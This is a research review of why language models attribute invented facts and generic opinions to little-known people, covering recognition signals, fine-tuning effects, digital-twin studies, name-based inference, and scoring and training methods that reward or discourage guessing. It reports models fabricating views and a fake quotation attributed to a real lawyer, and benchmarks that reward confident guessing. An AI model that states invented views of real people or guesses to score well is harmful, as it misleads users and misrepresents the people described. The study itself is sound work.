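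Errors about familiar names are also harder to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, complete 12,293 facts each. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. A large change meant that the error came from something the model associated with the name. For example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name and the city often appear together. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of someone it has never encountered, the name has had little effect on the answer.

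Errors that depend on the name, like the one about Obama, look much like correct recall inside the models. Detectors that read Llama's internal states scored between 0.48 and 0.69 at telling these errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.86 and 0.93 for errors that did not depend on the name. Training the model to decline worked on 33 per cent of the errors that depended on the name and 82 per cent of those that did not.

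Fame still made answers more accurate overall, as these results for Llama show:

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Wrong, based on associations with the name | Wrong, not based on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

If the two refusal rates applied equally to both groups, errors per 100 questions would fall from 95 to about 18 for the least popular subjects, and from 48 to between 15 and 16 for the most popular. The difference would almost disappear, and most of the remaining errors about popular subjects would be the kind that looks like recall. But an answer about an obscure subject would still be more likely to be wrong, because so few of the answers were right to begin with. Half-familiar names are therefore the riskiest only if a model declines nearly all questions about unfamiliar ones.

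Extreme fame seems to reduce the risk of error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models by asking them to choose between scientists. Error rates were lower in all eight model settings when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1 per cent. In one setting, the rate fell from 10.9 to 5.1 per cent. The paper attributes the errors to particular associations, such as a scientist's link with an institution or an award, which can override a condition in the question.

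A model may have a signal for each fact as well as one for each name. Tamoyan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the smaller Gemma's internal state just before it answered. The classifier predicted with 82 per cent accuracy whether the model could recall the fact, compared with 51 per cent for a random baseline. If a model used such a signal, it could recognise Karpathy and still decline to name a paper.

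The test was easy, however. Roughly, a fact counted as known if the right answer was among the model's 500 most probable tokens, and as forgotten if it was among the least probable 30 per cent. Many half-remembered facts would fall between those limits. The classifier also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when deciding whether to answer.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that methods that look for doubt in a model's wording were the worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no verbal sign of uncertainty. Among methods based on uncertainty, those that use the model's internal states detected confabulations best, but a reader of a chatbot's answer about Halloway has only the wording.

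### Recognition in current models

The experiments on internal signals described so far used small or older models, but researchers can test newer commercial ones by asking them about names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models in October 2026 whether they recognised 995 famous people and a set of matched invented names, and told them not to guess. The models recognised 93 to 99 per cent of the famous people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also claimed to recognise 5 per cent of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna 15 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 per cent.

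Some of those claims may be correct. Wang and Song screened out the names of notable people, but an invented name can still belong to a real, obscure person. The false claims matter for someone like Halloway, because a model that wrongly treats her name as familiar may not decline to answer questions about her.

Names can also seem familiar because they resemble other names. When Wang and Song changed one letter in a famous person's name, the models connected it with that person in 66 to 95 per cent of cases. This helps when the user has mistyped a name, but Halloway is one letter away from the more common surname Holloway, and a model could connect her with a better-known Berit Holloway if there were one. Even a correctly spelled name can refer to more than one person. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measured how well five models' internal states grouped mentions of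 the same person or thing and separated mentions of different ones. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, where 1 would be perfect.

Wang and Song also found a sign that recognition affects what a current model states. They gave the models short texts that named a person but did not mention a job, and asked which job the text stated or implied. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous namesake's real job in 17 per cent of cases, but never did so for invented names or for the 14 famous people it had failed to recognise, although 14 is a small sample. The other two models correctly answered that the text did not indicate a job.

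Asking a model whether it knows someone is a poor substitute for measuring what it can recall. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew various subjects, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) had newer models choose which of two names they recognised better, then compared the rankings with what 36 models could state about each name. A model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely the other models knew a name. Among the names the model itself knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with what it could state about them. But the models almost always chose a name they knew over an invented one.

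A model may also know a person's work but not the person. In Li and Shi's tests, 78 per cent of the models recognised the software library Tianshou, but only 22 per cent recognised its creator, Jiayi Weng. Across 11 such pairs, mentioning the work in the question did not, on average, help the models recall anything else about its creator. So if a farmer adds to a question that Halloway measures carbon in ploughed fields, the answer may sound better informed even though the model has recalled nothing more about Halloway.

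### Questions that make guessing easy

Whether a model declines also depends on what the user asks. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented people, companies, landmarks and other subjects. They asked models questions such as which country Tedoso Hall is in and who runs Dalete Systems, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. Since the subjects were invented, the right response was to decline, and any specific answer counted as a hallucination.

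The researchers suspected that models guess more readily when one simple rule connects subjects with answers. To measure this, they took real examples of each relation, such as landmarks and their countries, and extracted the model's list of numbers for the subject, *s*, and for the answer, *o*. Using three-quarters of the examples, they fitted a single formula for the relation:

*ô* = *Ws* + *b*

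Here *ô* is the predicted answer, and the table of numbers *W* and the list *b* are the same for every subject. On the remaining examples, they calculated the average of

cos(*ô*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)

The cosine (cos) is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The score measures how much closer the formula gets to the right answer than the subject's own list does. Relations with high scores are called linear. In the paper's examples, a landmark's country scored 0.94 and a company's chief executive scored 0.62.

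Models hallucinated more on relations that were more linear. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84 in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, 0.90 in a model with 24 billion and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear rule gives the model a plausible answer even for an unfamiliar subject, and that without such a rule the model is more likely to decline.

They did not test that mechanism directly, and there is another possible explanation for the link between linearity and hallucination. Some relations have few common answers, which makes guessing easy whether or not the relation is linear. When the researchers controlled for the effective number of answers, the link was no longer statistically significant, although it held under their other controls. Hallucination also depended heavily on the instructions. The main tests told models to answer with a short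 phrase. When the researchers instead told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know, most models hallucinated rarely or never.

None of the 15 relations was an opinion. Whether someone favours nuclear power is probably more like a landmark's country than a company's chief executive, because there are few possible answers and they often correlate with a person's party or profession. Both explanations therefore predict that a model will readily attribute a position to a stranger. A person's reason for holding the position is more individual, so it may be more like a company's chief executive. Researchers could check this by fitting the formula to people with recorded views on one subject and then asking the model about invented people. Lu and colleagues' method would need at least 41 recorded views for each subject.

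### Facts that exist and opinions that may not

All these experiments on recognition and recall concern facts such as where a player was born or who wrote a paper. Even when a model fails a question like this about a real person, there is a right answer it could have learned. Halloway's view of nuclear power is not on record, so Tamoyan and colleagues' method, which requires a right answer, could not classify that question as known or forgotten.

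A signal for information that nobody has made public would help. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in an earlier Gemma chat model that tended to differ between correct and wrong answers, separating them with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, it was active on sentences about a fire whose cause was still under investigation or a man whose condition police had not disclosed. Those sentences resemble the correct answer about Halloway and nuclear power, but the researchers did not test the direction on questions about people's opinions.

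## Why an invented view is usually a generic one

If a model has no information about what Halloway thinks of nuclear power but answers the farmer's question anyway, it will probably give a generic view. A generic view is a position typical of a group, such as soil scientists, that a model attributes to one member without evidence about that member. Training pushes models towards such answers because, when a model cannot tell people apart, the most common answer is wrong least often.

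### The default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what models do with questions that go beyond what they learned in pretraining. They looked at fine-tuning, the later training in which developers show a model example questions together with the answers they want. Some of these examples concern things the model already has information about. For the rest, it has nothing that connects the question to the answer, but it can still reduce its errors by learning which answers are common among such examples. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess":

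*P*<sub>blind</sub> = arg min<sub>*P*</sub> Σ *L*(*P*, *s<sub>i</sub>*)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the desired answer to example *i*, and *L* is the penalty for predicting that answer with the probabilities *P*. The formula does not include the question, so the blind guess is the same whatever the user asks.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on exam questions with four options, A to D. In one training set, the desired answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the desired answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C. The training sets differed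 only in the answers to unfamiliar questions, so those answers must have determined the default that each model approached.

The same thing happened with trivia questions that weren't multiple choice. A model trained on the true answers to unfamiliar questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced those answers with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead.

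Kang and colleagues did not test opinions, but their formula can be applied to them. Suppose the unfamiliar examples are about people's views of nuclear power, and 70 per cent of those people favour it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the desired answer. If the model gives "favours" a probability of *p*, the average penalty is

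−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *p* is 0.7. It is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 1.39 when *p* is 0.99. The model therefore learns the group's actual split. But if the chatbot's software always selects the most probable token, the chatbot will describe every member of the group as being in favour.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a scoring rule rewards or penalises them, can have the same effect. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a right answer scored 2 points, a wrong one lost 3, and declining to answer scored zero. The model learned to decline unfamiliar exam questions, since a random choice among four letters loses 1.75 points on average. But under the same rule, attributing a group's majority view to a stranger in that group would gain points on average whenever more than 60 per cent of the group share the view.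 If 70 per cent share it, the average gain would be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points.

That calculation assumes the scorer has the right answer. Developers often score answers with a second model, called a reward model, which may have no more information about the person than the first. Kang and colleagues found that a standard reward model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects. When they used this scorer to train a model to write biographies, 53 per cent of the claims in the biographies were true. With a scorer trained to give low marks to unfamiliar material, the figure was 64 per cent.

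A generic view depends on the person's group, so a blind guess that ignores the question is not yet one. But a question about Halloway is only partly unfamiliar. Her name may be new to the model, while "soil scientist" and "nuclear power" are not. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not cover such partly familiar questions, but one of their examples suggests what happens. They asked a fine-tuned model for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, and it answered that Sam was a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a little boy named Jimmy. The invented premise suited the show's title, and the equivalent for Halloway is an invented opinion that suits her job.

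### Right for 70 people and wrong for 30

Suppose that 70 of 100 soil scientists favour farmland carbon credits. A model that attributes this view to all of them is right about 70 and wrong about 30, including Halloway. If their profession is the only information the model has, no other policy is more accurate. If it matched the group by answering "favours" at random 70 per cent of the time, it would be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

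All 30 errors are about the people who disagree with the majority, and the model repeats them every time anyone asks. A developer who checks the model against all 100 people finds that it is 70 per cent accurate, but it is always wrong about Halloway on this question. Hers is also the kind of opinion a farmer would most want reported correctly, because he could have guessed the majority's view himself.

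The model's answer depends only on a person's profession, even for the 70 people it gets right. Asking the same question about a different or invented name (a swapped-name control) would produce the same view.

The odds get worse when a user asks for a whole portrait. If each of four answers about Halloway has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24 per cent. On average, 2.8 of the four will be right, so a colleague may find the portrait broadly convincing. Real opinions are not independent, though. If the same 30 people dissented on all four questions, the portrait would fit the other 70 perfectly and be wrong on every point about the 30, including Halloway.

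### Hundreds of answers per person

More information about a person should make a model's answers less generic. Researchers have tested this with digital twins, which are language models given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then asked both the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes towards hiring by algorithm.

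The researchers measured closeness, which is 1 if the twin gives exactly the person's answer and 0 if their answers are at opposite ends of the scale. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's.

| Information given to the model | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
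| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions, including the 14 facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in closeness between the last two rows is not statistically significant. Correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

Predictions can correlate better with people's answers without getting any closer to them, as an example from the paper shows. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so it is one point off each time. Given their full profiles, it might predict 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still one point off each time. Such twins may be useful for working out which of two people is more likely to agree with something, but that is not what the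 farmer is asking about Halloway.

The full twins' answers were also closer to those of twins given only demographic facts than to the real people's answers, with average gaps of 13.2% and 25.2% of the scale. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports a similar loss of variety in a comparison with a 2020 survey of American voters. When a prompt described a type of person, the model tended to give the view most commonly associated with that type, and minority views within the group were reduced or disappeared.

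### Group membership or other opinions

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared how much demographic facts and a person's earlier opinions help a model predict that person's views. The study used the votes of 5,775 members of the debating website Debate.org and asked nine open models to predict whether each member would agree with a further proposition. The score averages how well a model predicts agreement and how well it predicts disagreement, and guessing scores about 50. The models averaged 50.5 with no information about the member, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with earlier opinions and 57.8 with both.

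The results behind these averages varied by subject. Demographics helped considerably on politics and religion, where earlier opinions added little. Earlier opinions helped more on sport, cars and travel. Malone and colleagues suggest that political and religious beliefs are tied more closely to group membership, while tastes in sport depend more on personal experience. A generic view is therefore more likely to be right on some subjects than on others. Halloway objected to farmland credits because of her judgement about measurement, which would be hard to predict from her age, sex or party. The models had between 3 and 14 billion weights, so larger ones might make better use of the same information.

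The paper also gives an example of a model overstating its evidence. The profile described a 23-year-old man as agnostic. He had disagreed that people are God's main focus and agreed that humans should rely more on logic than on faith. The model's reasoning referred to his "established atheism", and it predicted that he would reject the claim that only a God can explain the universe. The prediction is reasonable, but the man had not called himself an atheist. If the model had described him to someone else as an atheist, that would have been a false attribution.

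### People with unusual traits

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models were more accurate for people with scores near the middle of the range than for those with unusually low or high scores, which the models often estimated as closer to average than they were.

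A low average error doesn't show that a model has used the evidence about a person. On openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population's scores. But its error was about 0.2 for the highest-scoring quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest-scoring quarter. Half the people in the sample scored 4.25 or more, so a tendency to predict high openness kept the error small for most of them. Two smaller models had an average error of only 0.47 on the same trait without being given any posts.

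This study tested four older models, and it looked at personality, which is not the same as opinion. GPT-4 did much better when the researchers gave it a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. This suggests it could depict an unusual person when given an explicit description, but such descriptions seldom exist for people who are little documented.

### Why interviews gave better results

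*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that models can get beyond generic answers. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An automated interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later.

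With only demographic facts, the model picked the participant's own answer 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent if it had given everyone the sample's most common answer. Adding the interview raised its accuracy to 69.4 per cent, and adding other survey answers as well raised it to 72.8 per cent. Participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the extra information closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographic facts alone and the participants' consistency.

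Park and colleagues also repeated a test from Peng and colleagues' study, checking whether each simulation agreed more with the real person or with a simulation that had no information about anyone. The demographic version matched the uninformed simulation 75 per cent of the time and the person 61 per cent. The version with interviews and surveys matched the uninformed simulation 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent. Rich information can make a simulation more like the individual than like the model's default.

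The two studies disagree partly because they measured accuracy differently. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' paper calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas they calculated theirs across people for each question. Suppose the usual answers to three questions are 2, 4 and 6. A model that gives those answers for everyone will correlate well with most people's answers across the three questions, but it cannot show how people differ on any one of them. Measurement can't explain the whole disagreement, however, because the exact-match score of 72.8 per cent is also well above what the most common answers would achieve.

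A more important difference is probably how relevant the background information was to the questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantively overlapped with the interview protocol. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. More than half of the questions in Peng and colleagues' profiles came from personality tests, which reveal little about whether someone would share a particular article.

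Both teams also trained conventional statistical models on other people's answers to the same questions, and the results support this explanation. In Peng and colleagues' study, such a model had a correlation below 0.29 even after training on 650 people. In Park and colleagues' study, one scored 72.6 per cent, almost the same as Claude. So Peng and colleagues' profiles seem to have held little information that any method could use. Their team also tried several newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation in any set-up was 0.232. Nobody has run Claude Opus 5.5 on the same questions, so the choice of model may still account for some of the difference between the two studies.

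The two studies had similar results when the model had little information about a person. Park and colleagues asked participants to write a short paragraph about their background and personality, much like the biography on a university's staff page. Simulations based on it scored 59.7 per cent, no better than always giving the most common answer, and leaned strongly towards a demographic stereotype of the person. The full interviews averaged 6,491 words, and the model still scored 67.1 per cent when the researchers removed 80 per cent of each transcript at random. That left about 1,300 of the person's own words on many subjects, whereas Halloway's public record of opinion is two sentences on one subject.

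Simulations also tie people's views too closely to their political ideology. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations, and still 0.38 in the simulations that used interviews and surveys. A model that has learned one of Halloway's political opinions may therefore infer too many others from it.

Much larger personal archives may allow a closer imitation, at least of how someone writes. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a system ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it chat with the researcher's friends and colleagues. When the system and a human friend both imitated the researcher, the judges picked the system as the real person 7 times out of 10, too few rounds to rule out chance. They were judging vocabulary, personality and knowledge of the researcher's life, and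 the topics were imaginary emergencies such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper. A system could do well at this and still get the researcher's opinions wrong. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which imitations of a volunteer failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. The farmer doesn't know Halloway, so he would have trouble noticing a mistake.

### Politicians with long records

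Models do much better on national politicians, whose votes, speeches and press coverage appear often in the training data. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT-3.5 which of two US senators was more conservative. They calculated a score for each senator from 5,151 such comparisons. The scores correlated at 0.967 with a standard scale that political scientists derive from senators' votes.

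Much of that figure reflects party. The prompts stated each senator's party and state, so a model with no other information could still have put Republicans at one end and Democrats at the other. Within the parties, the correlation was 0.838 for Democrats and 0.649 for Republicans. The results on single issues are better evidence that the model had learned about individuals. It ranked Bernie Sanders as the most liberal senator overall but put him in the middle of the Democrats on gun control, and it placed the Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski among the Democrats on abortion rights. The senators' states may have helped with some of these placements. A test with invented senators from the same states and parties would show whether they did.

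Even for politicians, a model may describe a person's reputation rather than their record. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) describes models' estimates of politicians' positions as much closer to measures of how people perceive politicians than of how they behave. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), for example, the model generally placed members of the Green bloc further left than their votes did. The Greens are known for standing to the left of the Social Democrats, but in the period studied they had often moved towards the centre to strengthen alliances there. The model also handled differences among the Social Democrats less well than differences within other blocs.

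A town councillor also belongs to a party, but there are few or no published speeches to show where he disagrees with it. A model can give him his party's position on a bypass, and this may well be right, but it would give the same answer for another councillor from the same party.

### What a name suggests

A model can also infer a person's group from the name itself. Early language models associated common first names with famous people. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that OpenAI's GPT-2, given only the word "Donald", assigned a 70.8 per cent probability to "Trump" as the next word. When the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend, the probability was still 34.1 per cent. The effect also appeared in reading tests, for which the researchers wrote short passages about two people, with questions, and then swapped the two names. One model, RoBERTa-large,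 changed its answers in 9.8 per cent of cases on average, but in 34.6 per cent when one of the names was Hillary.

Chatbots are far better than those models at telling one Donald from another, but they are also good at inferring a person's background from a name. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that models identified the ethnicity of voters in Florida and North Carolina with up to 84.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.2 per cent for a standard statistical method that uses surnames and addresses. They also identified the religious sect of Lebanese voters 64.3 per cent of the time.

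Some names signal a group more clearly than others. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, four models given only a title and a name identified Arab names as Arab in 93.5 per cent of answers, but Black names as Black in only 45.8 per cent. One of the four, Mistral, replied that it could not tell for 72 per cent of the names. Models are presumably more likely to attribute a group's generic view to people whose names clearly signal that group.

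When a model describes a real person, it is hard to distinguish this kind of inference from recall. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the race of 1,000 local elected officials in the United States from their names and cities with 90.4 per cent accuracy. Answering "White" every time would have scored about 65 per cent. Removing the city made the model considerably less accurate for officials but not for ordinary voters. One explanation is that the city helped the model recall particular officials from news sites or campaign pages.

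*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) offers a way to detect such guesses. Suppose a model states that Halloway is a citizen of Norway. The researcher then has the model complete a sentence by naming a country where "Berit Halloway" is a common name. If Norway is among the ten most probable completions, the original answer may have come from the name alone. The test cannot prove that it did, since a model that had read about a Norwegian Berit Halloway would probably give the same completions.

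These recent studies measured whether models can infer a group from a name, but not whether they then attribute that group's opinions to the person. The second step is plausible because models rely heavily on demographic facts when a prompt states them. Berit is mainly a Scandinavian name, so a model might give Halloway a view it associates with Norwegians even if she was born in Ohio. The farmer couldn't tell from the answer that the view came from Halloway's first name.

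### When the request supplies the view

A model can also take an invented view from the wording of the request, including any position the user has already taken. If the farmer asks why Halloway supports carbon markets, the question assumes that Halloway does, and the model becomes more likely to give reasons than to correct the assumption. An article that argues for a position has the same effect. When a journalist writes "as one expert has explained" after making a claim, the quotation that follows nearly always supports the claim.

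In *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You*, the American libel lawyer Mark Sableman (2026) describes an online article about a celebrity's libel case that introduced him as "a nationally recognized media attorney" and then quoted something he had never said. The article's theme was that publishers must laboriously verify every assertion they print. Sableman writes that non-lawyers may believe this, but that it is inconsistent with the constitutional rules for cases about public figures. The invented quotation supported the theme and so misstated the law on which he is an expert.

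The quotation came with a source, "Truth or Consequences: Avoiding Defamation in the Digital Age", in blue and underlined like a web link. Sableman did not remember writing such a piece, but he briefly wondered whether the quotation had some basis. Nothing opened when he clicked on the title, and the page's code contained no link. The author's biography was for a George Daniel but described "Richard's reporting".

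Sableman concluded from these signs that an AI program had written the article to attract clicks on advertisements. He also suggested that the program's instructions set the theme. This fits what he found, but it is a guess because he had not seen the instructions. If he is right, the view was not generic in the sense of being typical of his profession, since libel lawyers would be the first to reject it. The quotation was written to fit the article's argument, and his job title was used to give it authority.

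Sableman has published a lot on libel, and he thinks the model's training data probably included some of his articles. If so, his published work did not protect him, because nothing required the program to consult it. His firm had the quotation removed, but the rest of the article stayed online. For a while the site also attributed a second invented quotation to him, which readers would have found harder to doubt because it was closer to what he has written.

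## Training a model to say it does not know

A chatbot with no information about Halloway's view of nuclear power could say that it does not know. Developers can train models to do this, but the tests they use to compare models usually reward guessing.

### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing carries no penalty. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about birthdays concerned base models, but they also argue that this kind of scoring is why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. They prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test scored this way, however unsure the test-taker is.

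They admit that the proof is trivial, and the argument depends more on how common such tests are. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks each answer from 1 to 10 and, judging by the marking guide, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. A developer can add a test that penalises hallucination, but a model that does well on it by abstaining will lose points on all the others.

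Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one checkable answer, and showed how much a right-or-wrong score can hide.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini was two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made nearly three times as many errors. If a model has no information about the view of a little-documented person such as Halloway, the relevant figure is how often it invents an answer when it doesn't have the right one, rather than its accuracy. Out of every hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini failed to get 78 right and gave a wrong answer to 26 of those, or 33 per cent. o4-mini failed to get 76 right and gave a wrong answer to 75 of them, or 99 per cent.

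### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is zero when *p* equals *t*, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above the target. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. At a target of 0.75, a guess that is 70 per cent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. If the guess is 80 per cent likely to be right, the expected score rises to 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the model should answer.

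Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. The American SAT once did it, and so have some Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the target, and they want the main benchmarks to adopt it, not only specialised tests of hallucination. If a test does not state its penalty, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the penalty means a single model can do best at every target by adjusting when it answers, though the paper leaves open whether existing models would adjust in this way.

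Rescored with the penalty at *t* = 0.5, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini would get −4 points per hundred questions and its o4-mini would get −51. With the larger penalty at *t* = 0.75, they would get −56 and −201. A model that declined every question would score higher than both, but neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

An early method was to train models on examples of uncertainty. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-Tuning* to counter the guessing that ordinary fine-tuning encourages. They had a model answer each training question once. If it answered correctly, they added "I am sure" after the correct answer in the training example. If not, they added "I am unsure" there instead. They then trained the model on these examples. A developer can ask the resulting model for an answer, ask whether it is sure, and withhold the answers it marks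 as unsure.

The researchers tried this on three open models with 3 to 13 billion weights. On questions that contradicted common sense or included made-up concepts, the trained models declined 87 to 99 per cent of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined only 1 to 35 per cent of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusing is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. After training on five sets of questions, their R-Tuning models were better than the alternatives at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence on a sixth set. The evidence was weaker when they trained on a single set and tested on unfamiliar subjects from the same set, where R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons.

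In a second version, the researchers sorted the questions by how consistent the model was. They asked each question ten times and calculated

*u* = −Σ *p<sub>j</sub>* ln *p<sub>j</sub>*

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer *j*. Ten different birthdays give a *u* of about 2.3, and the same birthday ten times gives zero. They marked the half of the questions with the highest *u* as unsure. This version generally worked better than the first. The sorting needs no correct answers, so it could be useful for questions whose answers nobody has recorded.

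### Reinforcement learning with three scores

Later methods use reinforcement learning, with a separate score for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' rule gives the same scores at *t* = 0.5.

The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. For each question, the training software samples a group of responses from the model, scores them all and compares each with the rest of the group:

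advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of one refusal and one invented answer. Under a rule that gives −1 to anything but a right answer, both score the same, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. With three scores, the refusal gets 0 and the invented answer gets −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1 and the model becomes more likely to decline. If the group has a refusal and a right answer instead, the refusal scores lower and the model becomes more likely to answer. The same reward can therefore teach a model to decline some questions and answer others.

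With this method, a model that has started to decline everything could keep doing so, because if every response in a group is a refusal, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a law that describes when training with penalties for errors collapses, and a way to repair it.

Wei and colleagues compared several methods on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. These are the averages for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model did not get right:

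| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong when not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 100% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |

Models trained with R-Tuning and TruthRL declined almost the same number of questions, but the TruthRL model gave 11 more right answers per hundred questions and was better at declining those it would have got wrong. Compared with prompting alone, TruthRL reduced right answers by about one per hundred questions and wrong answers by 33. On another open model, Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced right answers by four per hundred and wrong answers by 48.

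The researchers also varied the score for declining, this time testing Llama on CRAG with retrieval:

| Score for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer a score of zero because it does best on their overall measure, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost three points, as it does at *t* = 0.75, the model trained with +0.5 would do better. False statements about a real person arguably deserve the larger penalty.

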